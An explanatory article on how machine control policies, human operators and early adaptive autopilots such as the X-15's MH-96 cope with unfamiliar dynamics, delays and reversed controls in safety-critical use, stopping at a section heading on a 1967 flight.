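# How well machine control policies carry over to unfamiliar systems and environments in safety-critical use

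## What a control policy is and why it can fail on a different system

A control policy is a rule that turns observations of a machine into commands for it. A thermostat's policy turns the heat on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it is warmer. Cruise control sets a car's throttle from the difference between the chosen speed and the measured one. A modern robot's policy is often a large neural network that turns camera images and joint angles into motor commands many times a second. Engineers write some policies by hand and train others, either through trial and error with a numerical reward (reinforcement learning) or by fitting the policy to recorded demonstrations (imitation learning).

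Most control policies suit one machine in one setting. If the machine or the weather changes, a policy that worked well may work badly or even make matters worse, whereas trained people often adjust within seconds. Policies now steer aircraft, cars and robots that share space with people, so it is important to know which changes a given policy can handle.

The controlled system, which control engineers call the plant, is the machine or process that the policy acts on. Its dynamics are the way its state (position, speed, temperature and so on) changes in response to commands and outside forces. The interface between the policy and the controlled system is the sensors, actuators, delays, units and software through which observations come in and commands go out. In feedback, a command changes the system, the sensors register the change, and the next command depends on what they registered.

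Feedback makes it possible to control a machine without knowing its exact properties. A cruise control with two fixed settings, one for its response to the present speed error and one for its response to the error accumulated so far, can take a car from 25 to 30 metres per second in about five seconds whether the car weighs 1,000 kg or 3,000 kg. The car's mass is part of the context, meaning the properties that differ between systems or environments and that the policy may have no direct way to measure. Feedback also creates danger, because a correction that is too strong, too late or in the wrong direction produces a new error, and the policy then responds to that error as well.

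How much a failure matters depends on the use, so the same network can be harmless in a racing game and safety-critical in a car. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment, applies the term "safety-critical" to anything whose failure could have catastrophic or critical consequences. Catastrophic means a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, significant but reversible environmental damage, and losses of at least $1 million. The definition depends only on severity, so a function can be safety-critical however rarely it fails. The standard uses probability only later, to rate the risk.

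### Four kinds of change

A heavier load changes a system's dynamics even when its parts and connections stay the same. If a car's mass triples, the same force from the engine produces a third of the acceleration. The cruise control described above can handle this change, but a policy for emergency swerves might not.

A policy can face different hardware because it is moved to another machine or because a part breaks. Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, tested the first case in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. They ranked about 500 car models by how unusual their mass, dimensions, drive train and other features were, then trained policies on the most typical 80% and held back the rest. On the 25 km Nürburgring circuit, a policy that used only its current observation completed laps with 95.9% of the familiar cars and 81.9% of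 the unusual ones. Hardware can also change gradually during use. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, point out that a falling battery voltage lowers the maximum torque of a robot's motors, and that wear slowly alters the stiffness and play in its joints.

A changed interface alters the link between the controller and the machine's mechanics, but not the mechanics themselves. In November 2018, Air Astana flight KC1388, an Embraer 190, took off in Portugal after heavy maintenance. Technicians had wrongly installed the cables controlling the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll an aircraft, so the ailerons worked in reverse. Flight data released by the Portuguese investigators and described by FlightGlobal show the aircraft rolling more than 90° to the left while the yoke was turned hard to the right. The crew looked for headings out to sea so they could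 ditch, then regained enough control to divert to Beja, where they landed on the third attempt. The investigators' final report, quoted by the aviation publisher Halldale, gave the cables as the probable cause and listed weak quality assurance and the aircraft's design and maintenance instructions as contributing factors. These were trained pilots, so it isn't safe to assume that people always adjust quickly.

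The environment can change while the machine and interface stay the same. Suppose ice cuts the friction coefficient μ between tyre and road from 0.8 to 0.1. The shortest possible stopping distance from 20 metres per second, v²/(2μg), grows from about 25 metres to about 200. No braking policy can stop the car in less than that, so the car has to slow down before it reaches the ice. Some failures on an unfamiliar system therefore come from physical limits rather than poor control, and a policy can avoid them only by acting early.

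*A Comprehensive Survey of Cross-Domain Policy Transfer for Embodied Agents* (Niu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the differences another way, into gaps in appearance, viewpoint, dynamics and morphology (the robot's shape). It places dynamics where the body and the environment interact. That seems right, because ice is part of the road but affects the policy by changing how the car responds. The categories overlap and are mostly useful for helping testers decide where to look.

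### One loop and three ways to break it

A loop with a single variable is enough to show how a good policy turns into a dangerous one. Let e be the error, say the distance of a vehicle from the centre of its lane. The policy issues the command k·e, where k is a number that the designer chose. Each step of time removes b times the command from the error, where b stands for how strongly the controlled system responds. Then

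e(next) = e − b·k·e = (1 − kb)·e

so every step multiplies the error by 1 − kb. The error dies away if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which means that kb has to lie between 0 and 2. A designer who has measured b might choose k so that kb = 0.8. The factor is then 0.2, and the error falls by 80% a step.

If b triples while k stays the same, as when a lorry with a policy tuned for a full load drives back empty, kb becomes 2.4 and the factor becomes −1.4. Each correction overshoots the centre by more than the error it was correcting, so the vehicle swings from side to side, 40% further each time. If b instead changes sign, as with the Embraer's ailerons, kb is −0.8 and the factor is 1.8. The error then grows by 80% a step in one direction, and correcting harder makes it grow faster.

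The third failure needs no change in b, only a delay. Suppose each command takes effect one step late, so that the correction arriving now answers the error of the step before:

e(t+1) = e(t) − kb·e(t−1)

To solve this, try an error that every step multiplies by the same number z, so that e(t) = zᵗ. Substituting and dividing by zᵗ⁻¹ gives

z² − z + kb = 0

with the solutions z = (1 ± √(1 − 4kb))/2. When kb is above 1/4 the square root is imaginary and the two solutions are complex conjugates, which means that the error oscillates. Their product equals the constant term, kb, so each has size √kb, and this size is the factor by which the swings grow or shrink per step. The loop is therefore stable only while kb is below 1. Take kb = 1.2. Without delay the factor is −0.2 and the error falls by 80% a step, as quickly as in the original tuning. With the delay the size is √1.2, about 1.095, and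 the swings grow by nearly 10% a step.

The table follows an error that starts at 10.

| Loop | kb | Step 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tuned | 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| b three times as large | 2.4 | 10 | −14 | 19.6 | −27.4 | 38.4 | −53.8 | 75.3 |
| b reversed | −0.8 | 10 | 18 | 32.4 | 58.3 | 105 | 189 | 340 |
| b half as large again | 1.2 | 10 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
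| The same, one step of delay | 1.2 | 10 | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 |

Starting from the original tuning, a 50% stronger response alone does no harm. A one-step delay alone makes the loop sluggish but safe, with swings shrinking by about 11% a step at kb = 0.8. Together, as the last two rows help show, the two changes make the loop unstable. Testing the policy against one change at a time would not reveal this.

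### Why learned policies are especially exposed

The designer of that loop can calculate its safety margin from the equation. Without delay, b can grow to two and a half times its measured value before anything goes wrong. A neural network provides no such figure. Its training rewards whatever works on the training system, so the policy can come to depend on anything regular there, such as a constant friction, a fixed delay or a flaw in the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can do very well in simulation just by exploiting the simulator's errors. The difference between simulator and reality, which roboticists call the reality gap, is often widest in the interface. Most simulators assume that a motor delivers torque at once and in proportion to the command. Real motors lag and have dead zones, their firmware contains filters that the manufacturer does not disclose, and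 messages between computers arrive late or not at all. The arithmetic above shows that even a little unmodelled lag can matter.

A policy can also fail on the system it was developed on, because its own commands affect which states come next. An image classifier's answers usually don't affect which pictures it receives later, but a driving policy that drifts towards the kerb will next receive a view from near the kerb. If the human demonstrators never drifted, the training data contains no such view. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, build on a bound for how these errors accumulate. If a policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visited, it would make about Tε mistakes over T steps if it stayed in such situations. But one early mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where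 every remaining step is also wrong, so the expected total can reach the order of T²ε. With ε at one in a thousand and T at 100, the expected number of mistakes rises from 0.1 to as many as 10.

Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what the learner should have done in the states it reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. The number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover from a single mistake without many further mistakes. However, DAgger requires running a partly trained policy to find out where it makes mistakes, which is a problem on a real machine if the errors can kill.

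The T²ε bound suits discrete choices, where a command either matches the expert's or is a mistake. Steering angles and motor torques are continuous, so an imitator is nearly always slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that for some systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator of a smooth, deterministic expert makes larger errors in use than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially rather than quadratically with the number of steps. This holds even when the system is stable, meaning that disturbances would die out if the policy did nothing.

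The proof uses two systems, each with an expert who stabilises that system but would destabilise the other, and gives the learner too little data to tell which system it is controlling. Doing nothing would be safe on both systems but would imitate either expert poorly. A learner that imitates well will destabilise one of the systems. When the three researchers simulated their construction, zero commands and random commands both ended with smaller errors than every learned policy. The construction is deliberately hard, and the theorem does not imply that every machine behaves this way, but it does show that a low error on recorded data is weak evidence of how a policy will behave in use.

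Several common practices in robotics avoid this problem, and the analysis partly explains why they are popular. One is action chunking, in which the policy executes a short sequence of commands, four or eight in the simulations, without using new observations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that this guarantees stable behaviour if the chunks are long enough and the system is stable when left alone. The paper also analyses adding noise during expert demonstrations, so that the data include recoveries from small deviations. With chunking, however, a policy that runs for eight steps without new observations relies on the machine to settle by itself, and a fault or a new load may remove that stability.

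### Contexts for training and contexts for testing

Researchers in reinforcement learning describe a whole family of related systems as a contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process models one system in steps: the system is in some state, the policy issues a command, a reward follows, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the command. The contextual version adds a variable c for everything that differs between members of the family. Lightly simplified from Kirk and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it is the collection

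M = (S, A, O, C, R, T, φ, p(s₀|c), p(c))

Here S is the set of states, A the commands, O the observations and C the contexts. The dynamics T(s′ | s, a, c) give the probability of the next state s′ after command a in state s and context c. R is the reward, φ(s, c) is the sensor reading, p(s₀|c) is the distribution of starting states in context c, and p(c) is the probability of each context. In the one-variable loop, the state is e, the context is b, the dynamics are e′ = e − b·a, and the reward could be minus the size of the error. In the survey's driving example, the road surface affects T, weather and lighting affect φ, and the city affects the starting states.

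Two clauses in the definition matter for safety. The context c stays constant within an episode, so the definition covers a part that breaks mid-flight only if c describes the whole schedule of changes ("the left motor fails at step 400"). The set of commands is also the same for every context, so robots with different numbers of motors do not fit the definition without some further translation.

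To measure how well a policy carries over, the experimenter chooses a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. The goal is the highest expected return (the sum of rewards) on the test set after training on the other. The generalisation gap is the difference:

gap(π) = return of π on C_train − return of π on C_test

A small gap does not show that a policy is good. According to the survey, a policy that issues random commands has a gap near zero because it is about equally bad everywhere. Expected return is also a weak measure for safety-critical use because it is an average, so a policy that performs very well in 99 contexts and crashes in the hundredth can still score well.

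"Unseen" also covers two different tests, one on new contexts drawn from the same range as the training contexts and one on contexts outside that range. According to *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a result measures extrapolation only when all the test contexts lie outside the training limits. Grooten and colleagues kept their typical and unusual cars strictly apart. In a second experiment, they varied the mass and engine power of one car between 75% and 125% of normal during training and tested from 50% to 150%, so a single average over the test range would mix results from inside and outside the training range.

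The formalism does not guarantee that transfer is possible. Kirk and colleagues observe that it is easy to construct families in which success on new contexts is impossible without prior knowledge of them. If b was positive in every training context, the data don't show what to do when b is negative.

### Tolerating a change and responding to it

A policy can handle a change of context by tolerating it or by changing its own behaviour. Engineers call the first kind of policy robust and the second adaptive. In the one-variable loop, a smaller k tolerates more growth in b. Halving k, so that kb = 0.4, lets b grow fivefold before the loop becomes unstable, but the error then falls by 40% a step instead of 80%. Roboticists seek a similar margin for neural networks by training one policy on many randomly varied simulators, a method called domain randomisation. But no fixed k can tolerate a reversal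 in the sign of b, because the policy fails whenever k and b have opposite signs.

A policy with memory can do better because, after one step, it can compare the change in the error with the command it issued, estimate b, and reset k so that kb is 0.8 again. With reversed controls, the error rises from 10 to 18 after the first command, which is in the wrong direction, then falls to 3.6 and 0.72. But this rule fails if the interface delays commands by one step. The first command then appears to have no effect, so the estimate of b is zero and the rule makes k infinitely large. The original fixed policy would still have brought the error down despite the delay.

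In the racing experiment, adapting to the car helped on the Nürburgring, where the unusual cars were hardest to drive. The adaptive policy of Grooten and colleagues, which infers the car's properties from recent observations and commands, completed laps there with 89.0% of the unusual cars, compared with 81.9% for the policy without memory. Both policies completed laps with 95.9% of the familiar cars. Giving a policy the system's true properties helps less reliably than one would expect. A version that received the car's actual properties completed laps with 89.6% of the unusual cars on the Nürburgring, but with 85.3% on a short rallycross track, where the policy without memory completed laps with all of them. A likely reason is that the unusual properties are themselves inputs unlike any in training.

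A policy can adapt even when the weights of its network don't change. Kirk and colleagues argue that a fixed policy may suit high-stakes uses better than one that keeps learning, since every update would mean repeating an expensive verification. But they count policies that use memory to adapt within an episode as fixed, provided their weights stay frozen. Even after an inspector certifies such a network, it can respond differently to the same observation depending on what the machine did earlier in the episode.

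## How human operators adapt: experiments of the 1960s and later retests

Aerospace engineers of the 1960s wanted to know how pilots respond when a vehicle suddenly handles differently because a stabilising device has failed, the centre of gravity has shifted or a rocket has dropped a stage. They gave people a simple tracking task on a display, let them settle into it, and then changed the controlled system without telling them. The claim that trained people adjust within seconds draws heavily on these experiments.

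To recognise an adjustment, the engineers first needed a description of how a person controls a system that stays the same.

### The crossover model

In the standard task, a dot drifts away from a mark and the person moves a stick to bring it back. A compensatory display shows only the error, which is the distance between the dot and the mark, while a pursuit display shows the target and the machine's response separately. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, treat the person in such a task as quasi-linear. In their model, a linear rule turns the error into stick movements, and the "remnant" is the part of those movements that the rule doesn't explain.

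The linear rule depends on the system. The crossover model, named after a property of the loop and due to the engineer Duane McRuer, describes what stays the same from one system to the next. If Y_h stands for the person and Y_c for the controlled system, people adjust Y_h until

Y_h · Y_c ≈ ω_c e^(−τs)/s

In this notation, multiplying a signal by s gives its rate of change, dividing by s accumulates it over time, and e^(−τs) delays it by τ seconds. The delay covers the person's decision time and muscle lag. Person and system together respond strongly to slow errors and weakly to fast ones. At the crossover frequency, ω_c, the response is as large as the error. The approximation holds only near ω_c, but behavior there largely determines whether the loop is stable.

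If the target stands still, the equation becomes de/dt = −ω_c·e(t − τ), so the error falls at a rate proportional to its size τ seconds earlier. The crossover frequency ω_c corresponds to kb in the one-variable loop of the previous section, and the delay limits it in the same way. At the edge of instability, the error oscillates with constant amplitude and the delay equals a quarter of the oscillation's period. The loop is therefore stable only when ω_c·τ is below π/2, about 1.57.

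Dividing the equation by Y_c gives the rule that the person has to supply, and the table shows this rule for three idealised systems. In *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, Tohidi and Yildiz (2020) fitted curves to older measurements. The table's last column uses those curves, evaluated here for a target whose fastest component is 1.5 radians per second.

| System | The stick sets | Required rule Y_h | In practice | ω_c (rad/s) |
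|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | position | ω_c e^(−τs)/(Ks) | move the stick at a speed proportional to the error | 5.1 |
| K/s | speed | ω_c e^(−τs)/K | hold the stick at a distance proportional to the error | 4.5 |
| K/s² | acceleration | ω_c s e^(−τs)/K | deflect the stick in proportion to how fast the error is changing | 3.2 |

The third system is the hard one. Suppose that the person treats it like the second and pushes against the error in proportion to its size, so that e″ = −k·e(t − τ), where each prime marks a rate of change. For a short delay, e(t − τ) is roughly e − τe′, which gives

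e″ ≈ −k·e + kτ·e′

The last term acts like friction with the wrong sign, so it amplifies the swing. The operator can correct this by responding to e + T·e′, which is roughly what the error will be T seconds from now. Engineers call this anticipation lead. The last term then becomes −k(T − τ)·e′, which damps the swing if T is larger than τ. A person who controls acceleration therefore has to look further ahead than their own delay, τ.

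Operators who control tightly have little margin if the system changes. Tohidi and Yildiz used 0.3 seconds as their participants' average delay. With a crossover frequency of 4.5 rad/s, ω_c·τ is 1.35. If the system then began to respond about 16% more strongly, the loop would reach the edge of instability unless the operator eased off. An operator who controlled more gently might not need to change anything.

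### Changing the system without warning

In some of the earliest measurements, Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gradually moved people from position control to speed control and back over about six seconds, and their errors took about 13 seconds to settle. This account comes from Weir and Phatak's 1967 report for NASA, *Model of Human Operator Response to Step Transitions in Controlled Element Dynamics*, which suggests that Sheridan was measuring late fine-tuning rather than the response to a sudden change.

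To study sudden changes, Young and colleagues (1964) used the simplest possible system, a pure gain that could switch between values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 with either sign. Because the moving target also causes errors, they averaged the error over many switches and subtracted the average error measured when there was no switch. *Adaptive Manual Control*, Van Ham's 2021 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reviews the results. When the sign reversed, the error rose sharply for about half a second and then fell as quickly. After an increase in gain, the first correction came within about 0.3 seconds, and the error returned to its usual bounds after one or two seconds. When gain and sign changed together, people corrected the sign first and then the gain. The published results cover only two participants, who had practised all the gains and reversals and knew that switches would come.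 The crew of flight KC1388 presumably had neither practised reversals nor expected one when their ailerons worked backwards.

Weir and Phatak built their account on further recordings by Jerome Elkind's group at Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a research company in Massachusetts. The participant sat in a student's chair with a lightweight control stick in the right armrest and tracked a target whose motion combined slow sine waves. At some point the equipment replaced the controlled system with another that differed in gain, in sign or in order (whether the stick set position, speed or acceleration). It did this only when the old and new systems had nearly the same output, so that no jump on the screen would reveal the change, and the target was moving fast enough for the difference to matter.

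In all five recordings of changes between the three idealised systems, the participants adapted within about three seconds. Weir and Phatak count a person as adapted once they have roughly taken up the behaviour suited to the new system and started to reduce the remaining error. Each recording is a single run, and at least one participant was relatively untrained, but the times agree with averages from the group's larger experiments. Weir and Phatak also cite other experiments in which people adapted in two to three seconds even when the change posed no threat and they had not consciously noticed it.

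Participants did much worse when the system became unstable. They began with speed control, 4/s, and the system then changed to ±8/(s(s − a)). The dot runs away faster as a increases, with its speed doubling every 3.5 seconds at a = 0.2 and every 0.53 seconds at a = 1.3. Participants lost control in about half of the attempts, and the experimenters stopped those runs. This happened even though they had more practice than participants in the earlier series and knew that the next system would be an unstable one of this type. According to Weir and Phatak, a skilled person who starts on such a system, instead of being switched to it, can keep it under control for four minutes with a as high as about 1.5.

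They give three probable reasons for the losses. Sometimes *a* was too large, so the error built up before the person could act. Sometimes the dot reached the edge of the display, which hid how large the error was and how fast it was growing. And sometimes the target's own movement misled the person about which way the error was heading.

The adaptation times come only from runs in which people regained control, so quoting "about three seconds" without the failure rate would be misleading. The figure mostly describes trained people using one stick and one moving dot, and switching between a few types of system. They also sat in chairs that did not move. Melvin Sadoff of NASA had skilled pilots track pitch in a simulator while he introduced failures of the devices that stabilise or damp an aircraft's pitch. Weir and Phatak report that with a fixed cab and a central stick, the pilots adapted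 in three to six seconds in three of the five cases. When the cab moved, they generally took longer to adapt and made larger errors after a damper failure. Replacing the central stick with a side stick and an arm restraint removed much of this added difficulty.

Nobody in 1967 could explain the difference. Weir and Phatak thought the type of stick was unlikely to be the cause by itself, because people adjust their muscles to different sticks and end up controlling in much the same way. They conceded that their model does not apply to a moving cab with a central stick, and that this limits its use for the problem of most interest, failures in flight. At the time, only Sadoff's data combined motion, an aircraft-type stick and skilled test pilots.

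### What the operator does in those seconds

Weir and Phatak divide the response into phases according to how the stick moves. In the first phase, people apply the old rule to the new system, and the error grows. This phase lasted about half a second in one change from position to speed control. It ends once the error is large enough to notice and the person has had time to react.

The person then makes a correction that is close to the fastest one possible. When the stick sets acceleration, the quickest way to remove an error is to push the stick hard one way, then equally hard the other way, and let go when the dot reaches the target. Suppose the error is 1 cm and growing at 1 cm per second, and the stick can accelerate the dot by 4 cm/s² in either direction. The first push stops the dot in 0.25 seconds, by which time the error has grown to 1.125 cm, and then brings it halfway back in another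 0.53 seconds. The second push brakes the dot for 0.53 seconds. The whole manoeuvre takes 1.3 seconds. Once the error and its rate are small, the person settles into the crossover behaviour suited to the new system.

The evidence for near-optimal correction is limited. Weir and Phatak argue that a single set of recordings with this pattern is enough to make the model useful as a limiting case, which is a lenient standard. Of the five successful unstable runs they print, two show almost no overshoot, two overshoot slightly because the second push came late, and the run with a = 1.3 is clearly not optimal. In an experiment they cite, only 25% of the cases followed the optimal pattern, even though people were told to track as fast as possible. It seems safer to say that people can correct this way than that they usually do.

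In the two recordings where the sign did not change, the participants still reversed the stick, then noticed the mistake and reversed it again. The same series contained many sign reversals, and missing one is far worse than reversing needlessly. Weir and Phatak suggest that people had therefore learned to reverse first. If so, they were fast partly because they correctly guessed what the experimenters were likely to do, and the same guess would slow them down on a different mix of changes.

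Young and colleagues had proposed that adaptation consists of detection, identification and modification, in that order. Miller and Elkind (1967) modelled the first two steps mathematically for systems in which the stick sets speed. In their model, a trained person has an internal estimate K_m of the system's gain. After moving the stick by Δc, the person expects the error's rate of change to alter by −K_m·Δc, and compares this with the actual change. If the discrepancy is large relative to its usual scatter, the person concludes that the system has changed, then looks among the other systems they have practised for one that would explain what they saw.

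Their experiment used gains of 10, −10, 2 and −2. Someone used to a gain of 10 who moves the stick by 0.1 expects the rate to fall by 1. If the gain has become −10, the rate rises by 1 instead and the discrepancy is 2. If the gain has dropped to 2, the rate falls by 0.2 and the discrepancy is only 0.8. The three participants released a button when they noticed a change. According to van Ham's review, they always identified increases and reversals correctly but mistook almost half of the decreases for reversals, and the model made most of the same mistakes. Matching people's errors as well as their successes is better evidence for a model than a good average fit. Participants probably misidentified decreases because a weak system moves the dot so little that the target's own drift can hide even the direction of the response. The model detected changes about 0.4 seconds before the participants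 did, which van Ham attributes to the time people need to react and calculate.

Weir and Phatak leave identification mostly unexplained, but they point out that the first hard push can serve as a test. Reversing the stick causes a jump in the error itself if the stick sets position, in the error's rate if it sets speed, and in the error's acceleration if it sets acceleration. On this view, the person acts before knowing what the new system is. Phatak and Bekey (1969) extended this idea with what they called a supervisory control algorithm. When the error or its rate passes a set limit, the person switches to the rule for the next most difficult system they know. If the error later passes a second limit, they switch again. The person therefore changes their control rule before identifying the system, and identifies it by finding a rule that works.

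All of these models select from systems the person has already practised, so none explains how someone adapts to an unfamiliar kind of system. The experiments could not show this either, because they tested trained participants on familiar kinds of system.

### Retests with new participants

Phatak and Bekey had checked their algorithm against one well-trained pilot flying a simulated vertical take-off aircraft when its stabilising feedback failed. Van Ham tested the first of their limits with six aerospace students who had done similar tracking tasks before. Each student completed 16 runs, for a total of 96. Between 30 and 45 seconds into every run, the system changed from roughly speed control to roughly acceleration control, and the students pressed a trigger on the stick when they noticed the change.

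The limit was twice the largest error rate seen in normal tracking, applied to both the error and its rate. Only one button press, about 1% of the total, came at values beyond it. In nearly 93% of the runs, neither quantity passed the limit after the change, so the algorithm would have kept controlling as if the system had not changed until the run ended. The students noticed much smaller deviations, mostly between two and four times the usual standard deviation of their own error or error rate.

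This is strong evidence against the limit as a general rule, but weaker evidence against the original experiment, because the two studies used different systems. Van Ham recommends repeating the test with the original systems. A limit of 3.9 standard deviations did better. With that limit, 47% of detections would have come between 2.2 and 7.4 seconds after the change, the range van Ham expected from an earlier study. The students made 50% of their detections in that range. However, van Ham chose the 3.9 limit using the same 96 runs, so it needs testing on new data.

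The button presses were a poor measure of adaptation. Their median came 6.6 seconds after the change, and some came more than 40 seconds after, by which time an unadapted student should have had serious trouble controlling the system. Van Ham therefore used the stick movements to estimate how strongly each student was responding to the error's rate of change, the anticipation needed for acceleration control but not for speed control. Averaged over the runs with quick presses, this response reached its new level 7.2 seconds after the change, compared with 7.9 seconds for the runs with slow presses. Some students had evidently changed how they controlled the system long before they noticed the change.

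Those seven or eight seconds are compatible with the three seconds of 1967 because the two studies measured different things. Van Ham timed how long one component of behaviour took to reach its final average, using a sliding three-second window that blurs sudden changes, whereas Weir and Phatak looked at when the error came back under control. The students also said the changes were hard to detect, and van Ham concluded that experience with ordinary tracking had not prepared them well enough. Comparing adaptation times between people, or between people and machines, is meaningful only if the same definition is used for both.

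Tohidi and Yildiz used control theory to model how a pilot adapts. Their model pilot keeps adjusting its parameters to reduce the gap between the real system's behaviour and a reference, which is the loop that the crossover model predicts for a well-adapted person. They proved that the gap shrinks to zero if the pilot's delay is short enough. They then compared the model with 11 students who used a joystick to control three types of system. Each system's gain rose by 50% and any other parameters fell by half, and they tested both a sudden and a gradual version of each change.

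The average difference between the model's output and the participants' did not differ significantly from zero in any of the six comparisons. For one sudden change, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.032 to 0.019, while the target swung as far as about 0.97 to either side of zero. But the test averages signed differences over the whole run, so overshoots cancel undershoots. Because the target was a sum of sine waves centred on zero, an output that stayed at zero would probably have passed too. The test also shows little about how well the model matches participants in the first few seconds after a change. The plots for one of these changes are better evidence, because the model's output almost always stays between the highest and lowest of the participants' outputs. In *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay*, Habboush and Yildiz (2022) extended the theory to a pilot whose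 aircraft has its own adaptive controller, and proved that the errors stay bounded for short enough delays.

The most searching retest concerns a model by Ronald Hess, in which the pilot controls both the position of the machine and its speed. Let R be the speed that the pilot wants at a given moment and Ṁ the actual speed. The model squares the difference between their sizes, |R| − |Ṁ|, keeps its sign, and smooths the result to give a signal x. The pilot begins to adapt when

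√|x| ≥ 3 · rms(√|x|)

where rms is the root mean square, a kind of average size, in normal tracking. While the condition holds, the pilot's response to speed changes in proportion to x, and the response to position changes along with it. Hess used the model to simulate failures that make an aircraft harder to fly.

Jakimovska, Pool and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Hess Adaptive Pilot Model for Modeling Human Operator's Control Adaptations*, tested Hess's model on recordings of ten people who had no tracking experience before training for the task. They used a pursuit display, and the controlled system again changed from roughly speed control to roughly acceleration control. They added a human delay, which Hess had left out, and fitted the model to each person. Three people's data were too inconsistent to fit. With Hess's original smoothing, the model triggered adaptation for only one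 of the other seven. With less smoothing, it triggered adaptation for five, but for only two of those five when the target followed a different pattern.

When the trigger did fire, the model fitted the behaviour after the change about 30% better than a version that could not adapt. But whether it fired depended heavily on when the change happened. Jakimovska and colleagues simulated the change at 1,000 different moments, and adaptation began in 53% of cases with one target pattern and 74% with the other, mostly when the target was moving quickly. The real participants changed their behaviour faster than the model did, and the model fitted best when its adjustment was not smoothed at all.

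The two people for whom the trigger never fired had the lowest crossover frequencies, about 0.75 radians per second. Their gentle control of the first system was already safe for the second, where it would have kept phase margins of 63° and 58° without any change. A swing at the crossover frequency could therefore have lagged by that much more of its 360° cycle before the loop became unstable. The tight control in the earlier example, with ω_c·τ at 1.35, leaves about 13°. When a cautious operator appears not to adapt, the reason can be that the change caused little trouble.

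When the change went the other way, from acceleration control to the easier speed control, the trigger did not fire for anyone. It depends on large errors, and errors do not grow when a system becomes easier. Yet Weir and Phatak cite experiments in which people did adapt to harmless changes, sometimes without noticing them. Jakimovska and colleagues propose that the model should also monitor changes in the pilot's control activity or in the stability margin. Alternatively, the model could use Miller and Elkind's calculation, which compares the effect of each stick movement with the expected effect and can reveal a change while the error is still small.

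## The first self-adjusting controllers, 1950s to 1980s

In the 1960s, the US Air Force and NASA flew an autopilot that adjusted itself, because a fast aircraft handles differently as its speed and altitude change. The force on a control surface is proportional to the dynamic pressure, ½ρv², where ρ is the air density and v is the airspeed. Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the effect of each degree of deflection, and climbing into thin air removes most of it. In the one-variable loop of the first section, this is a change in b. A controller gain k that suits one part of the flight can therefore be far too weak or dangerously strong in another.

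The usual remedy was gain scheduling, in which the controller measures airspeed and altitude and looks up a gain that engineers chose in advance. This requires reliable air data and a good knowledge of the aircraft. The X-15, a rocket aircraft dropped from a B-52 bomber, had limited air data. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), its pilots used the pressure-based airspeed and altitude readings only below Mach 2 and 80,000 feet (24 km), while the aircraft reached Mach 6 and 354,200 feet (108 km). Gregory's *Self-Adaptive Flight-Control Studies Applicable to Dyna-Soar* gives a more general reason for the Air Force's interest in self-adjusting controllers, which is that ordinary development programmes were not producing the best possible flight controls.

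### The X-15's gain changer

The third X-15 carried the MH-96, a self-adjusting control system built by Minneapolis-Honeywell, on 65 flights beginning in December 1961. The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation. A simple electronic model turned each stick movement into the response the designers wanted, a smooth approach to the commanded rate with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The system then multiplied the difference between the model's rate and the aircraft's actual rate by a variable gain and sent the result to the tail surfaces.

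A high gain makes the aircraft follow the model almost regardless of its own properties. If the actual rate settles at kb times the difference, then

actual = kb·(wanted − actual), so actual = wanted · kb/(1 + kb)

With kb at 4, the aircraft reaches 80% of the wanted rate, but only 67% if b halves. With kb at 50, it reaches 98%, and 96% if b halves. But the actuators lag, and a loop with lag becomes unstable above some value of kb.

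The MH-96 adjusted its gain to reach that critical value and stay there. According to Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, a filter picked out oscillations near the frequency at which the loop of servo and actuator would first become unstable, and a rectifier converted their amplitude into a steady voltage. A motor turned the gain up if this voltage was below a preset level and down if it was above. When b quadrupled, the oscillation grew until the motor had cut the gain to about a quarter of its earlier value. The system relied only on the small oscillation that marks the edge of instability, and never estimated b or anything else about the aircraft.

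This often worked well. In one test the crew flew with an experimental coating half an inch thick on one side of the horizontal tail, and the handling did not change. On a simulator, the MH-96 gave acceptable handling to versions of the X-15 that pilots could not control without it. Pilots also preferred it above the atmosphere and during re-entry, where its high gain damped out oscillations before the aerodynamic forces built up. But over the rest of the flight, they rated it about the same as the fixed-gain dampers in the other two X-15s. They could not feel the difference between the MH-96's constant damping ratio of 0.5 and the fixed-gain dampers' ratio, which varied but stayed at 0.3 or more.

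The gain was also seldom at its critical value. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements all had components in the filter's frequency band, and the gain changer responded as if the loop were going unstable, lowering the gain unnecessarily. Too high a gain was more dangerous. Above the atmosphere the tail surfaces do almost nothing, so the gain rose to its maximum. During descent b increased quickly, but slack in the mechanical linkage hid the small oscillation that should have brought the gain down. Very large signals could also hide it by saturating the electronics. On two flights the tail surfaces reached their maximum speed while responding to pitch commands, and since the same surfaces controlled roll, the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll.

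### The flight of 15 November 1967

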